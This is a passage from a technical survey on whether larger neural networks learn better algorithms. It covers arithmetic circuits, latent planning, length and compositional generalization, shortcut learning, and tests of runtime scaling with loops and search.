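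Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, slightly more heuristic units matched the sums Llama3-8B got wrong than the sums it got right, but together they gave the correct answer less support. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model fails because it has not stored enough rules, since fewer rules should then apply to the sums it gets wrong. The rules were present but too weak, which is closer to a lack of precision.

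Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B use to add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that each model represents a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The line and circles together form a kind of helix. The models then combine the positions of the two numbers to get the position of their sum, much like the Clock method in small networks.

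Each step of one on the circle for tens is a turn of 36°, so in the sum 36 + 59, 36 lies at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle for hundreds, the sum lies at 342°, which stands for 95. That circle alone would give the last two digits if the model were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. Neighbours are ten times as far apart on the circle for tens, and the line distinguishes 95 from 195.

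Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserting an internal state for the right one. A state rebuilt from the helix alone raised the right answer's score 86% as much as the real state did, compared with 37% for a polynomial with as many terms. They found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the last position, feed-forward parts in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers read out the answer. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, and the method explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other two models'. All three models are about the same size, so the study doesn't compare sizes, and Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models at other scales may learn different algorithms.

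Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size the company has not published. The researchers replaced the model's feed-forward parts with a more readable approximation made of "features", units that each respond to one recognizable concept, and found two parallel paths. One roughly estimates that the sum is near 92. The other looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining them gives 95. This method needs no carrying, but the estimate must be within 5 of the true sum, or 85 or 105 would be closer. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method with a carried 1.

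The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems. It helped the model predict the publication year of a journal volume from the volume number and the year the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Reusing one feature in many contexts requires fewer features than having a separate table for each, but there is no matching test of whether smaller models reuse their lookup features less.

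The three accounts may partly describe the same mechanism. A unit that responds to a remainder after division by 5 could be taking its input from the five-step circle. Claude's exact path resembles the ten-step circle, and its rough path resembles the line. The same computation can look like a collection of rules when researchers examine single units and like geometry when they examine whole layers. The choice of numbers probably matters too, because Llama 3 represents a number of up to three digits as one token, so it never had to work column by column in these experiments.

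### Mechanisms that do change with size

The clearest change appears in a task that small models fail. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to choose the noun before it writes "an".

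The two smallest models always chose "a", the more common article. Accuracy on "an" rose through the middle sizes and exceeded 80% only at 14 billion parameters. In the largest model, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that raised the score of "an". Switching these features off made the model less likely to write "an" in cases it had gotten right, and multiplying their activity by five helped in cases it had gotten wrong. On a similar task, models below 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog was left but still write "there are 1 dog", so a lack of knowledge does not explain the failures.

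Choosing the article to match the planned noun is right on more inputs than always writing "a", so it is a better algorithm in that respect, though not a shorter one. However, much of the improvement seems to come from using one mechanism more reliably. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also have planning features, but far fewer are active when these models get "an" wrong than when they get it right, and boosting the features improves their answers. The smallest models seldom have any active planning features. They also fit the task less well than the largest model, so this comparison can't isolate inductive bias.

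Planning over longer distances did not appear at these sizes. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme such as "rabbit" before starting a line of verse and then builds the line towards it. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified the rhyme early, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that the rhyme shaped the words before it.

Comparing languages tests economy more directly, because a model that handles English, French and Chinese with one mechanism has a shorter description than a model that uses three. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in each of these languages and found that it used largely the same features for the concepts involved. They then measured how often the same features responded to a paragraph and its translation. The overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller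 model, especially between languages with different scripts. They concluded that shared circuitry increases with scale.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) found that the similarity between different languages' circuits for subject–verb agreement rose with model size in some model families, but levelled off or barely changed in others. This result and Anthropic's could both be right, because Anthropic's concerns features across whole paragraphs and this one concerns circuits for a single grammatical task. But Anthropic compared only two models, and the smaller one may simply have known less Chinese.

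### More components or a different procedure

Whether circuits grow with model size depends partly on how researchers count. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the share of connections in the circuit fell from about 30% in Pythia-70M to about 3% in Pythia-1.4B. This appears to contradict Tigges and colleagues, but they counted components instead of connections. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Pythia-70M has 54 components (attention heads and feed-forward layers) and Pythia-1.4B has 408, so the larger model has more than 50 times as many possible connections. By this rough count, its circuit still has about five times as many connections, even though the share fell tenfold. The larger model's circuits also reproduced the full model's predictions less closely, so they may be missing more.

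The design of the attention layers can affect circuits more than model size does. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared circuits for three tasks in six models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. In models where groups of attention heads share some parameters, one or two heads did most of the computation. In models with ordinary attention, the computation was spread over tens or hundreds of heads, and the most important heads changed between easy and hard inputs. Anyone who compared a small model of one design with a large model of the other could easily mistake this difference for an effect of size.

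Even a single model may not have one circuit per task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) traced circuits for different versions of the same task and found that a circuit for one version often failed on another. When two circuits each failed on the other's version, they still shared a median of 45% of their most important connections, not far below the 54% for pairs that worked in both directions. Overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. It is even less reliable when the circuits differ in size, a problem that *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also discusses. For example, if a circuit of 100 connections lies entirely inside one of 1,000, their overlap is only 10%.

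Comparing functions avoids this problem. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learns a mapping from the components of one model to those of another, and uses the first model's circuit to predict the second's. If the predicted circuit preserves the second model's behaviour, the two circuits can correspond in function without matching part for part. Another test would be to switch off one of several heads in the larger circuit that seem to do the same job. If the others compensate, the circuit contains backups. If the model instead fails on one kind of input, the heads were doing different work.

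Circuit comparisons have covered only a small part of the range of model sizes in use. In 2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* put the practical limit of its circuit-finding methods at 2 to 8 billion parameters. Studies of larger models have had to examine fewer components or rely on an approximation of the model, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

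## Tests on inputs unlike the training data

When networks are too large to trace, researchers can compare them on inputs the training data did not cover, where different algorithms make different mistakes.

Suppose a network adds by a shortened version of the schoolbook method. It works out the carry into each column from only the three columns to the right, and if each of those adds up to 9, it adds no carry. This method is correct for every sum of three-digit numbers but fails on 9,999 + 1, where the carry passes through three nines. It would still get about 99.7% of random ten-digit sums right, because carries rarely pass through that many columns. A network can therefore score well on longer random numbers with a wrong algorithm, so a good test needs inputs on which the candidate algorithms give different answers.

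### The Neural GPU

The Neural GPU is a network built for learning algorithms. It stores its input in a grid of cells and applies the same small set of weights to every cell and its neighbours, once for each symbol in the input. Kaiser and Sutskever introduced it in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) and trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits. They tried 729 training settings per task. Many of the resulting networks could handle 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few made no errors on 2,000-bit numbers. The setting that produced the most successes used a large network, with 128 values per cell.

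A year later, in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever enlarged the network and trained it on a curriculum, for example multiplication in base 2, then base 4, then base 10. With both changes, it could learn decimal multiplication, which the original could not, and it was nearly perfect on random numbers of up to 100 digits. But such a network could get 2 × 2 right and fail when each 2 had many zeros in front of it. Networks trained on addition also did well on random numbers but were unreliable when a carry had to pass through many digits. Occasionally, a training run produced a network that could handle somewhat longer carries.

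Random tests would almost never reveal this flaw. A column passes a carry along only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A carry crosses ten such columns in a row in about one of every 200 million random additions of 100-digit numbers. The larger networks had learned harder tasks without learning the schoolbook algorithm.

Making a network larger was not always enough for it to handle longer numbers, even random ones. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) reports that a network with 192 values per cell learned base-4 multiplication with consistently good results on longer numbers, but failed at decimal multiplication. When the researchers wrote each decimal digit as four bits, networks of the same width learned decimal multiplication from five-digit numbers, and two out of five had an error below 1% on 50-digit numbers.

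### Language models and longer problems

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether size alone helps a language model solve problems longer than those it trained on. They further trained four versions of Google's LaMDA, from 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on two tasks: parity, on strings of up to about 20 bits, and finding the final value of a true-or-false variable in a short computer program with 3 to 8 operations. All four models, including the largest, were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on but got rapidly worse on longer problems.

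A variant of the parity task suggests why. Anil and colleagues fixed the length at 30 bits and trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones. Accuracy was 100% within that range and no better than chance outside it. They concluded that the model counts all the ones at once and has learned a separate answer for each count. Such a model would have learned no answer for 9 or 21. A model that went through the string bit by bit, switching between "odd" and "even", would not have this problem.

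Models with the same design, data and training loss performed very differently on longer strings depending on the learning rate and batch size. If two sizes are compared with one run each, a difference between them could easily come from these settings rather than from size.

Size did help when the models wrote out their steps after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. Given examples with only a few coin flips, a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA could track a coin through 20 flips. After further training on such prompts, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant throughout the solution. This fits the precision account, so a larger model could improve here just by making fewer errors per step.

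Later experiments disagree about whether greater size helps or hurts. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) found that larger recurrent models needed longer training texts before they could handle texts longer than those they were trained on. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) varied the size of small transformers on several formal tasks. Extra layers sometimes improved performance on longer inputs but made it much worse on one family of tasks. Extra width had little effect, whereas in the sorting study it hurt performance.

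Training time complicates all these comparisons. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) found that transformers' performance on longer texts peaked at 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without weight decay, the peak was higher and came at about 44,000 steps. Weight decay helped the modular-addition network switch from memorized answers to a general method, but it doesn't reliably lead to solutions that extend beyond the training data. If larger models peak at a different time, comparing sizes after a fixed number of steps could be misleading, as in the parity experiments.

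### Short programs and the RASP-L conjecture

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) directly link performance on longer inputs to how briefly an algorithm can be described. They use RASP, a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. A line of RASP can change every symbol separately, or compare pairs of positions and collect information from the ones that match. RASP has no loops. Their version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that transformers find hard to learn, such as arithmetic on positions, and each line needs at most one transformer layer.

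"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer trained to near-perfection will probably work on longer inputs if one transformer can do the task at every length, a RASP-L program can express the solution, and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on other inputs. The paper suggests this may be because transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data.

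As predicted, transformers handled inputs longer than those in training on four tasks with short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeats. A transformer trained to count up to 50 steps was nearly perfect at 100. Transformers failed on longer inputs for three tasks without short programs: addition, parity, and copying a string with repeats. Accuracy on addition and parity fell to chance when problems were five symbols longer than in training.

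Zhou and colleagues then made addition easier to program by adding markers to show which digits belong together and having the network write the answer from right to left, so that it could read each carry off the digits it had just written. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers even with the longest possible carries. With the markers but the usual left-to-right order, networks could add longer random numbers but failed completely on long carries, much like the Neural GPU. These networks handled long carries once the training data contained carries of every length. The researchers changed the algorithm by changing the format and the data, without making the network larger.

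A network needs enough layers for the program, but the conjecture doesn't imply that further layers make the program easier to find. A remark in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests instead that a small transformer might stumble on a short program, while a large one would start out mixing many computations together chaotically.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained transformer as a very long program in a variant of RASP, then delete and simplify parts of it. They count the simplified program as a success if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. They trained networks on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

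| Type of task | Best network extends to longer inputs | Program recovered if it extends | Program recovered if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 11 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 14 of 17 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

This is good evidence that success on longer inputs often comes from a short algorithm. The failures are harder to interpret because the method relies on simplifying assumptions about the network and can miss a program that the network does contain.

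Huang and colleagues also compare network sizes directly on one task, finding the most frequent symbol. They rewrote a one-layer network as a 56-line program and a four-layer network as a 16,201,616-line program. Both programs shrank to equivalent three-line versions, which count each symbol and output the most common one. The deeper network had therefore learned the same short algorithm as the shallower one, even though it could have learned many more alternatives. The researchers selected networks that did well on longer inputs, so their results don't show how often each size finds a short program, which is what the hypothesis is about.

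RASP-like languages are also an imperfect measure of what transformers find simple. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories with experiments on small transformers and large language models. One theory, based on a related language called C-RASP that can only count symbols, predicts that transformers will struggle to follow a chain of references through a text. Small transformers learned to do this and could still do it on longer inputs. Success also depended heavily on how the network encoded positions, and different tasks needed different encodings, so a poor encoding could hide any benefit of size.

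### New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that appeared separately in training. The evidence that larger networks do better is stronger here than for generalization to new lengths.

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) builds families of artificial tasks from a fixed set of modules. In the main family, each module is a grid of weights, and each task adds a few of these grids together to make a small network. Choosing 6 modules out of 32, for example, gives 906,192 combinations. The network being tested receives an input and a description of the task, and must reproduce the small network's output. The researchers trained plain networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters on some combinations and tested them on others.

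Given enough training tasks, larger networks consistently did better on new combinations. This held for several kinds of task description, including instructions in words and worked examples. The number of training tasks needed also grew much more slowly than the number of possible combinations. Results were similar for a second family of tasks, which involved choosing actions in a grid world.

The training tasks had to include every module, and the modules could not split into groups that never mixed. If modules 1 to 8 combine only with each other, and so do modules 9 to 16, the data don't determine what happens when a task uses modules from both groups. Results were worse when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were very common.

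Redhardt and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that networks tend to learn solutions of low complexity. They proved that a plain network can approximate every task in the main family using a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorizing every combination would take exponentially many. But the proof is also consistent with the precision account, because the required number of neurons includes a term proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is the permitted error. A larger network can therefore carry out the same construction more accurately.

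Another measurement makes it less likely that precision is the whole explanation. The researchers tried to read the chosen modules from the networks' hidden layers with a linear formula. This worked better in networks that did well on new combinations, and the relation held when the researchers varied model size. In some networks that did poorly, the information had faded from the deeper layers even though the input listed the modules directly. The successful networks seem to have organized the task differently, which is closer to a change of algorithm than to a gain in precision.

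The result has not held consistently on less artificial tasks. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that performance on new combinations of visual concepts depended on how many different combinations the training images covered, and that adding images alone was not enough. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues of language models that translate sentences into formal queries. Among models trained further on the task, larger ones generally did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, or did worse. When the models instead learned from examples in the prompt, larger ones did better, but smaller models with further training still outperformed them.

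### Shortcuts

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that larger networks relied more on shortcuts, the superficial cues that work only in the training data. If size made networks more likely to learn the true rule, larger networks should rely on shortcuts less.

Researchers trained image classifiers on two tasks. One was to recognize blond hair in photographs where most blond people were women, and the other was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, which mostly appeared against matching backgrounds. Training gave extra weight to rare groups, such as blond men. On the hair task, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of test photographs in the group where it did worst. Widening the network up to 96 times lowered average error but raised this worst-group error above 60%. On the bird task,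 the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all their training data had at least 42.4%.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this as a preference for memorizing fewer examples. In their simulation, the shortcut is wrong for 10% of the 3,000 training examples, so a network that uses it has to memorize about 300 exceptions. The true cue is noisy, and even the best rule based on it gets about 16% wrong, leaving about 480 exceptions. A network with room to store the exceptions therefore memorizes less by using the shortcut. A small network lacks that room, and because the rare groups carry extra weight, it does better using the true cue.

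When the groups were equal in size, the shortcut had 1,500 exceptions, and the largest models did best even on the worst group. So extra size can bias a network more strongly towards the most compact account of the training data, as the hypothesis says, and still make it wrong on more of the inputs that matter. However, the comparison doesn't isolate inductive bias, because the small networks did not fit all their training data.

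Later work suggests that the harm occurs only under some conditions. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) links the effect of width to class imbalance, and notes that other researchers found larger models more robust to natural changes in the data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a simpler kind of model that relying on a shortcut can lower the error on data like the training data. When it does, ordinary training does not penalize the shortcut.

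In language models, a shortcut can also come from the prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four example reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and added a meaningless word or sentence to the examples with one label. They then added the same text to the test reviews with the other label. The table shows the results for Meta's OPT models.

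| Parameters | Accuracy on ordinary film reviews | Drop with planted word | Drop with planted sentence | Drop on product reviews with planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 90.1% | 5.8 points | 21.8 points | 49.8 points |
| 2.7 billion | 86.1% | 0.8 points | 27.4 points | 58.6 points |
| 6.7 billion | 93.5% | 8.5 points | 23.6 points | 49.2 points |
| 13 billion | 96.0% | 20.6 points | 33.7 points | 34.6 points |

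Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts. Their results on film reviews roughly support this, but on product reviews with a planted sentence, the largest model lost the least accuracy. They also compared two GPT-2 models, and the larger one lost far more accuracy. But the smaller one was right on only about 50% of ordinary reviews, so it had little accuracy to lose. The planted word also goes with one label in the prompt's examples, so a model that picks it up is learning from the prompt, though not what the researchers intended.

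More recent results are mixed. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that larger versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model relied more on shortcuts when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, but when the models wrote out their reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter version did best on most data sets. A model can evidently have a better procedure and not use it unless the prompt calls for it. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was less robust than the 7-billion-parameter version to shortcuts based on writing style.

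### Separating better algorithms from wider data and smaller errors

Small errors in a network's weights can also add up as the input gets longer. Suppose a slightly wrong weight shifts the output by 0.005 for every position in the input, and the answer flips when the total shift exceeds 0.5. The network then works on inputs of up to 100 positions and fails on longer ones. A larger network that uses the same algorithm but has a shift of only 0.001 per position works on inputs of up to 500 positions.

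*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) found an error of this kind in small transformers trained on inputs of up to 51 symbols. At a length of 511, the networks got 60% of answers right. After the researchers rescaled one term whose effect grew with position and retrained the networks from the same starting weights, accuracy rose to about 85%. A larger network that still fails, but only on longer inputs, may have made a similar gain in precision. The evidence for a new algorithm is stronger if a whole type of mistake disappears, such as errors on long carries. Accuracy need not be perfect, since Zhou and colleagues expect some decline at extreme lengths even when a network has roughly the right program.

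A larger language model has usually read more text than a smaller one, so it may have already seen problems that are new to the smaller one. It can then do better on them without having learned a better algorithm. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained transformers with 1, 4 and 10 layers on the same data. The deeper ones learned faster, but networks of every depth failed to recall facts in new contexts when training had presented those facts in too few different contexts.

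*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (Wei, 2026) shows the clearest benefit of size among networks that fit their training data equally well. Four small transformers learned to judge whether a string of symbols is a legal arithmetic expression, and all four were perfect on strings of up to 12 symbols. The accuracy of the three smaller ones had collapsed by 50 symbols, while the largest, with 165,953 parameters, remained accurate up to 1,000.

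However, the legal expressions in the long tests had no brackets nested inside other brackets. A network can check most of such an expression by comparing neighbouring symbols, so it may not need the full grammar. Long strings did not require a large network either. A network of another design, which repeats one local rule until it settles, also reached 1,000 symbols with only 18,658 parameters. When Wei added more nested expressions to the training data, this second network handled deeper nesting but did worse on long strings, and a transformer of similar size showed the same tradeoff. A network that had learned a general algorithm for the grammar should handle both deep nesting and long strings.

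## Test performance as a function of runtime

A network with a correct algorithm can still fail on long problems because it runs out of steps. Many of the networks in the tests above had a fixed number of layers, regardless of input length. Researchers can remove this obstacle by letting a network use more runtime on bigger problems. They can then also measure the second property of an elegant algorithm, which is how slowly the computation it needs grows with problem size.

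### The least runtime for each problem size

The test has four steps:

1. Train networks of several sizes on the same task.
2. Give each network problems of several sizes *n*, and vary the runtime *T* on each.
3. Record the accuracy for every combination.
4. For each network and problem size, find the least runtime that reaches a chosen accuracy, such as 90%. Call it *T*∗(*n*).

Suppose *T*∗(*n*) grows as *c* × *n*ᵏ. On a log-log plot, this is a straight line with slope *k* and a height set by *c*. A network with a better algorithm, in terms of runtime, has a lower *k*, while a network that runs the same algorithm but does more in each step has a lower *c* and the same *k*.

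One problem size can't separate the two. Take an algorithm that needs *n*²/4 steps and another that needs *n* log₂ *n*:

| Problem size *n* | *n*²/4 steps | *n* log₂ *n* steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 64 | 64 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 384 |
| 256 | 16,384 | 2,048 |

At *n* = 16 they look identical, and at *n* = 4 the worse algorithm looks better. Between 16 and 256, the first cost rises 256-fold, which gives a slope of 2, and the second rises 32-fold, which gives a slope of 1.25. (The second is not an exact power of *n*, so its slope keeps falling towards 1 on bigger problems.)

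A more precise network can also produce a lower slope without a better algorithm. Suppose two networks run the same procedure of *n* steps, and each retries until a separate check recognizes a right answer. With a 1% error rate per step, a 90% chance of success takes 2 tries at *n* = 16 and 30 tries at *n* = 256, or 32 and 7,680 steps. With a 0.1% error rate, it takes 1 and 2 tries, or 16 and 512 steps. The slopes are about 2 and 1.25, just as in the table. To tell a better algorithm from fewer errors, researchers need to test many problem sizes, including larger ones, where the exponential growth in retries bends the line upwards. At *n* = 1,024 the more precise network needs 6 tries, and its slope between *n* = 256 and *n* = 1,024 is about 1.8.

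A lookup table looks like the fastest algorithm if the test includes only the problem sizes it covers, because the runtime it needs to reach 90% doesn't grow with problem size. It can't reach 90% on larger problems however long it runs, so the test has to include problems larger than any in training.

The number of operations per step also differs between networks of different sizes. If one step of a large network takes 16 times as many operations as one step of a small network, the large network uses fewer operations in total only if it needs less than a sixteenth as many steps. If this ratio is the same for every *n*, it changes *c* but not *k*. The number of operations per step can also grow with *n*, as it does with attention, which compares every position with every other. This raises the exponent when researchers count operations instead of steps, but by about the same amount for networks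 of the same design.

No study has run the whole test. In November 2026, the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) was still proposing experiments of this kind, including one that would vary the number of loops and the amount of working space on tasks of known reasoning depth. Existing studies cover parts of the test and define runtime differently.

### Search steps

In board games, runtime is the number of positions a program examines before it moves. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the networks ranged from one layer of one unit to eight layers of 1,024 units.

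Jones trained the networks with AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a tree search. The network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a hand-written procedure uses its suggestions to decide which continuations to examine. Jones used a search of 64 positions per move in training, then tested some of the networks on the 9 × 9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions. The networks played substantially better with larger searches.

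Training and search could replace each other. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a program needed about 15 times less computation at test time to play equally well, until it was examining only a single position. Jones measured this on one board size, so it shows a change in the constant factor but not whether the exponent changes. The saving also can't be attributed to network size alone, because training computation depends on how long a network trains as well as on its size. Jones reports that the training computation needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column, but that is not runtime.

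Jones also looked for sudden jumps in performance, which might have meant that a network had "achieved some key insight", but performance rose smoothly. A program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. The odds are the same in a toy game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has computation and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that an agent might have a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, though the match could be a coincidence. In that case more computation would give an agent more strategies to choose from, but not a better method of finding them. Smooth progress is fairly weak evidence for this, since a network could also improve its algorithm a little at a time.

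Even an exponent would be hard to interpret here. Suppose a program looks *d* turns ahead. If its network narrows each turn to 8 plausible moves, the search covers 8ᵈ lines of play, and if a better network narrows each turn to 4, the search covers 4ᵈ. The totals are 64 and 16 at two turns, and 262,144 and 4,096 at six. With the better network, the search grows more slowly with depth even though the search procedure is the same, and the network's better choice of moves could come from stored patterns.

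Later work extended Jones's results to other games but did not supply the missing exponent. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago rose in a similar way with training computation, and also rose with network size. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a new curve to Jones's results on search for one network with two layers of 128 units. Each position in its search took about 4.12 million operations, so a search of 64 positions took about 264 million. For a single network, converting positions into operations only shifts the curve sideways. With networks of several sizes, each curve would shift by a different amount, which could change the order of the networks.

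### Repeated layers

Because recurrent networks reuse their weights, they can run for as many loops as a problem requires. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained such networks on running parity, where each output bit gives the parity of the input up to that point. They trained on 32-bit strings with about ten loops. On strings of 40 and 44 bits, the networks were much more accurate when they ran extra loops, reaching 90% or more.

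Ordinary networks did not match this. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained some with up to 528 layers, and the best got 53% right at 40 bits and 27% at 44 bits. A 528-layer network did worse than the recurrent network even though it had more than enough steps and many more parameters, with 131 separately trained blocks instead of one. The recurrent networks settled the early bits first and worked along the string, as a person would. The study does not report an exponent or a constant for different network sizes.

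A year later, the networks in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) reached 512 bits after training on 32. They received the problem again at every loop, which kept them from losing it and getting worse when they ran for too long. Some also trained by continuing from half-finished solutions, so they could not rely on counting loops. The table gives the number of loops at which accuracy peaked and the exponent implied by the two lengths.

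| Training method | Loops at 48 bits | Loops at 512 bits | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start each time | 46 | 466 | 0.98 |
| Continuing from half-finished solutions | 26 | 237 | 0.93 |

The new training method nearly halved the constant and hardly changed the exponent. These figures are only a rough substitute for *T*∗(*n*), because a network may reach 90% well before its peak. Two lengths are also too few to show whether the line is straight.

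The networks' design also rules out an exponent much below 1 on long strings. Each layer sees only neighbouring bits, so information moves one position per layer, or at most about five per loop. The last of 512 output bits depends on the first input bit, which takes at least about 100 loops to reach it, whatever the width. When Bansal and colleagues varied the width, accuracy at 512 bits improved up to 400 units per layer and then levelled off. But they don't report how the number of loops grew with length at each width, which the test requires.

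Networks trained to favor speed, by penalizing errors more heavily in later loops, solved 72% of 512-bit strings, compared with 97% for the best method. They solved 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 mazes, where the best networks solved 97%. So a preference for speed can produce an algorithm that works on fewer problems. Hubinger expects this preference to matter less in larger networks.

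### One task at three network sizes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, came closest to the full test. They used looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly. In the main task, the network receives a list of rearrangements of four objects, such as "swap the first two", and at each position must output the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far.

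A network could work through the list of *n* items in order, which takes a number of loops proportional to *n*. It could also combine neighbours into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, which takes about log₂ *n* rounds, or 6 for 64 items. Attention connects distant positions directly, so the design allows both.

To find out which method the networks used, Zhang and colleagues recorded the loop at which the answer at each position stopped changing. They also replaced the network's internal state at chosen positions and loops, and saw damage only further down the list. Every network that learned the task worked through the list in order, covering a nearly constant number of positions per loop. The exponent was therefore 1 at all three sizes, and the constant was one divided by the number of positions covered per loop.

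| Repeated block | Runs | Median positions per loop | Range across runs | Loops for 64 positions at the median speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, width 128 | 16 | 2.00 | 1.86 to 2.42 | 32 |
| 2 layers, width 256 | 4 | 1.88 | 1.86 to 1.88 | 34 |
| 4 layers, width 512 | 4 | 2.73 | 2.09 to 3.33 | 23 |

The largest network has about 25 million parameters and the smallest about 1.6 million, so each loop of the largest takes very roughly 16 times as much computation. On this task, the largest network needs about a quarter fewer loops, a constant-factor reduction, but still uses around 11 times as much computation in total.

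Even the lower constant may not reflect what the smaller networks can do. Their speed depended almost entirely on how many loops they had in training. When training allowed 2*n* loops for a list of length *n*, the smallest networks solved 0.51 positions per loop. They solved 1.00 with *n* loops, 2.00 with *n*/2 and 4.00 with *n*/4. So the smallest networks ran faster than the largest ones in the table when training required it. For the networks in the table, the number of loops allowed grew with the logarithm of the list's length, so they had to work faster on longer lists. All of them learned a compromise between the speeds needed for short and long lists.

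Zhang and colleagues also changed the speed of networks that had already learned the task. Retraining with the tighter budget sped up networks from one position per loop to about 2.4, and retraining in the opposite direction slowed networks from 2.4 to 1.2. The constant can therefore change more than twofold while the network still works through the list in order. *Parcae* (2026) reports a related problem in small looped language models, which need more steps at test time to reach the same quality if they were trained with more loops. To compare *T*∗(*n*) across sizes, researchers have to give all the networks the same training budget, and should preferably repeat the comparison with several budgets.

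The 90% threshold also makes network sizes hard to compare. On lists of 32, both the smallest and the largest networks got about 95% of positions right after 12 loops, and neither had reached 90% after 8. On lists of 64, the smallest networks peaked at 66% after 24 loops and then got worse, so they have no *T*∗(64). Zhang and colleagues write that larger blocks hold up better on long lists, but their measurements do not support this for the largest one. With two and a half times the training schedule's loops, the smallest networks typically solved 33% of a 64-item list, the middle-sized networks 41% and the largest 9%.

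Whether a network learns a sequential or a parallel method seems to depend on its design. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard transformers, which have separate weights for each layer, learned parallel methods on this kind of task. Their own looped networks, which reuse the same weights, never did, even with position information that would have helped. The two kinds of method differ in how their runtime grows. The hypothesis predicts such a difference between larger and smaller networks, but here it came from reusing the weights.

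### When extra loops help

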